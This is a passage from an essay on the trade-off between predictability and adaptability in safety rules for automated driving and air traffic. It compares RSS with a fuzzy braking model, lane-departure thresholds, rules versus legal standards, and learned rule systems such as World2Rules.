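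| Gap | RSS | Fuzzy Safety Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | No braking required | No braking |
| 39 m | No braking required | Brakes at about 1.5 m/s² |
| Just under 24 m | Brakes at 6 m/s² or more after the response time | Brakes at about 2.8 m/s² |

The second rule is harder to state and would be harder to calculate on the road. But it gives anyone behind the car an early sign of what the car is doing, and a small error in judging the distance leads to only a small error in predicting the braking. The fuzzy model also braked far more often, in 6.5% of the adjacent-lane cases, though usually gently. Its inventors ran the comparison and successfully proposed the model for an amendment to Regulation 157, so an independent test would be useful. Regardless of their data, an explicit criterion with a longer formula can be easier to anticipate if its effect grows gradually.

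Automatic emergency braking is easier to learn than a self-driving car because it acts at the last moment, like the ground-avoidance system on fighters. A driver can learn that if it brakes, they have left it too late. Mattas and colleagues argue that an automated driver should avoid emergencies by driving defensively, which means acting while several reasonable options remain. People then have to learn how the car usually behaves. The paper cites research on an automated shuttle whose passengers often pressed the emergency button just to see how the vehicle would react.

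### Must predictability cost adaptability?

Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, studied a system that warns drivers who are drifting out of their lane, or steers for them. They treat the design as a conflict between preventing lane departures and leaving the driver alone. The system should act only when the expected safety benefit is large enough to justify the expected loss of driver autonomy.

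To see how this becomes a rule, suppose that preventing a departure gains 10 points and an unwanted intervention loses 3. A car is 0.6 metres from the line and drifting towards it at 0.3 m/s, so it will cross in two seconds. If there is a 5% chance that the driver won't correct in time, intervening has an expected benefit of 0.5 and an expected loss of 2.85, so the system should wait. Half a second before crossing, the chance might be 60%. The expected benefit is then 6 and the expected loss is 1.2, so the system should steer.

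The designers of ACAS X also weighed safety against unnecessary alerts, and the result was a table that nobody can read. Goodrich and Boer's trade-off reduces to a single threshold on the time to lane crossing. They chose that quantity partly because experiments show that drivers already use it to decide when to correct their steering. Drivers can perceive this time, so they don't have to know the points or the probabilities. Designers can't always find such a criterion, since two aircraft can move in more ways than a car between two lines. When they can, the system can make this trade-off and still be easy to anticipate.

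They also warn about inflexible thresholds. If the system treats a driver's normal style as unsafe, the driver may concentrate on avoiding warnings and pay less attention to speed and traffic. This can happen even when the driver can predict the warnings, because avoiding them takes effort.

Legal scholars have long discussed a similar choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because it is settled before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to draw up, but standards take more work each time somebody has to interpret them, so rules are the better choice for situations that occur often and in much the same form.

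By this reasoning, following another car is well suited to a rule because it happens constantly and a few speeds and distances describe most of it. A ship meeting a tug and barge in a crowded strait is poorly suited to one. RSS turns part of a legal standard, the duty to take reasonable care, into a rule for the common cases. Kaplow also treats complexity as a separate question, since a rule can have many exceptions and still be fixed in advance. It can therefore adapt to as many conditions as its authors are willing to write down, but people can remember and apply only so much of it.

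A study of software toolbars offers indirect evidence on how much people value predictability when it competes with performance. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues (2008) tested a toolbar that suggested buttons users were likely to need next, and separately varied how predictable and how accurate the suggestions were. Users were more satisfied when either improved, but accuracy had the stronger effect on how well they performed and how much they used the suggestions. The result may not apply to a car that brakes automatically, because a wrong toolbar suggestion doesn't hurt anyone and users can see it before acting on it. It still gives a reason not to assume that people will prefer a predictable system that is often wrong.

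Some gains in adaptability seem to require giving up a fixed answer. In *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019), simulated cars negotiated who should go first when one wanted to change lanes. More lane changes succeeded than under RSS, and the researchers report that safety was preserved. But because the outcome depends on the negotiation, if the cars exchange messages, a human driver next to them finds out who has priority only when one of them moves.

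### Rules learned from data

Engineers can also use data to set the numbers in a rule. *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model* describes work by Xu and colleagues, who adjusted the parameters of RSS using dangerous car-following events recorded in Shanghai. The adjusted version was safer than both the original and the human drivers. After that, the values can stay fixed and engineers could publish them, so the rule would suit Shanghai and still be an explicit criterion.

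*SafeCast* (2025), a program for forecasting how traffic will move, estimates limits such as maximum braking from the recent paths of surrounding vehicles instead of using static thresholds. Its developers want the forecasts to be more realistic and less cautious. If a car used such estimates to set its own safety distance, the formula would remain public, but the threshold would depend on how nearby vehicles had just moved. Nobody could know the threshold before the encounter, so it would no longer be an explicit criterion in any useful sense.

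Data can supply the rules themselves as well as the numbers. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) describes a system that learns readable rules about dangerous situations on airport runways and taxiways. It uses language models to turn incident reports into simple logical facts, such as which aircraft was on which runway, and does the same with images of routine traffic. A separate program then searches for rules that cover the incidents without also covering normal operations. An invented example is "two aircraft are in conflict if one is taking off from a runway and the other is crossing it".

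Language models make mistakes, so the system checks the facts repeatedly. It pairs each incident with a routine scene and discards the pair if no rule can separate them. It then adds the remaining pairs one at a time, checking that some set of rules still classifies every accepted example correctly. If none does, it removes examples from the new pair until the rest fit, or drops the pair. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) 23.6% higher than a purely neural method's and 43.2% higher than that of a method without the repeated checks.

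The result is a list short enough for a controller to read, but it may not contain what a controller most needs. As a last step, the system deletes any rule that covers fewer than a fifth as many incidents as the best-supported rule. If that rule explains 50 incidents, the system deletes one that explains 9. This removes many errors, but it could also remove rules about rare, real dangers, which look much like errors in the data. Javaux found that pilots forget conditions they seldom meet, and this procedure could delete the rules for those same conditions.

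Learned rules can also change more than a reader would expect. The search restarts whenever the system accepts new examples, so one more incident report could replace several rules instead of adding an exception to one. The order in which reports arrive also matters, because the system relies on those it accepted earlier. Someone would have to decide how often to publish a new list, and operators would have to learn it each time. Experts still choose the vocabulary, so the rules can't mention fog or a closed taxiway unless the experts included a term for it. These rules only identify dangerous situations, and a risk protocol would also need to prescribe responses.

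### Letting the operator set the margin

A simpler way to adapt a rule is to let the operator adjust it. An air traffic controller who prefers to keep aircraft 7 miles apart could enter that distance, so no program would have to infer it from past decisions. The advice would then match the controller's preferred distance, which seemed to matter most in the MAHALO experiment, and the controller would know the threshold because they chose it.

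Many of the people who need to predict a car's behaviour on the road didn't choose its settings. If owners could select a braking rate of 4 or 6 m/s² for the RSS limit, two identical cars at 20 m/s might have limits that differ by 20 metres. Intel's engineers keep one set of acceleration values for all vehicles for a related reason. Other road users don't know what a car plans to do, so a car that relied on its own plans could intrude on the space they need.

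A regulator could avoid much of this by setting a legal minimum distance that owners could increase but not reduce. A nervous passenger could then add 20 metres. Other drivers could still rely on the car to keep at least the minimum distance, although they would be less sure when it would start to slow down. The extra distance would also reduce the capacity of the road, so there might have to be an upper limit too.

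The display also needs to show the setting. Otherwise, someone who borrows the car could expect it to brake 20 metres later than it does.
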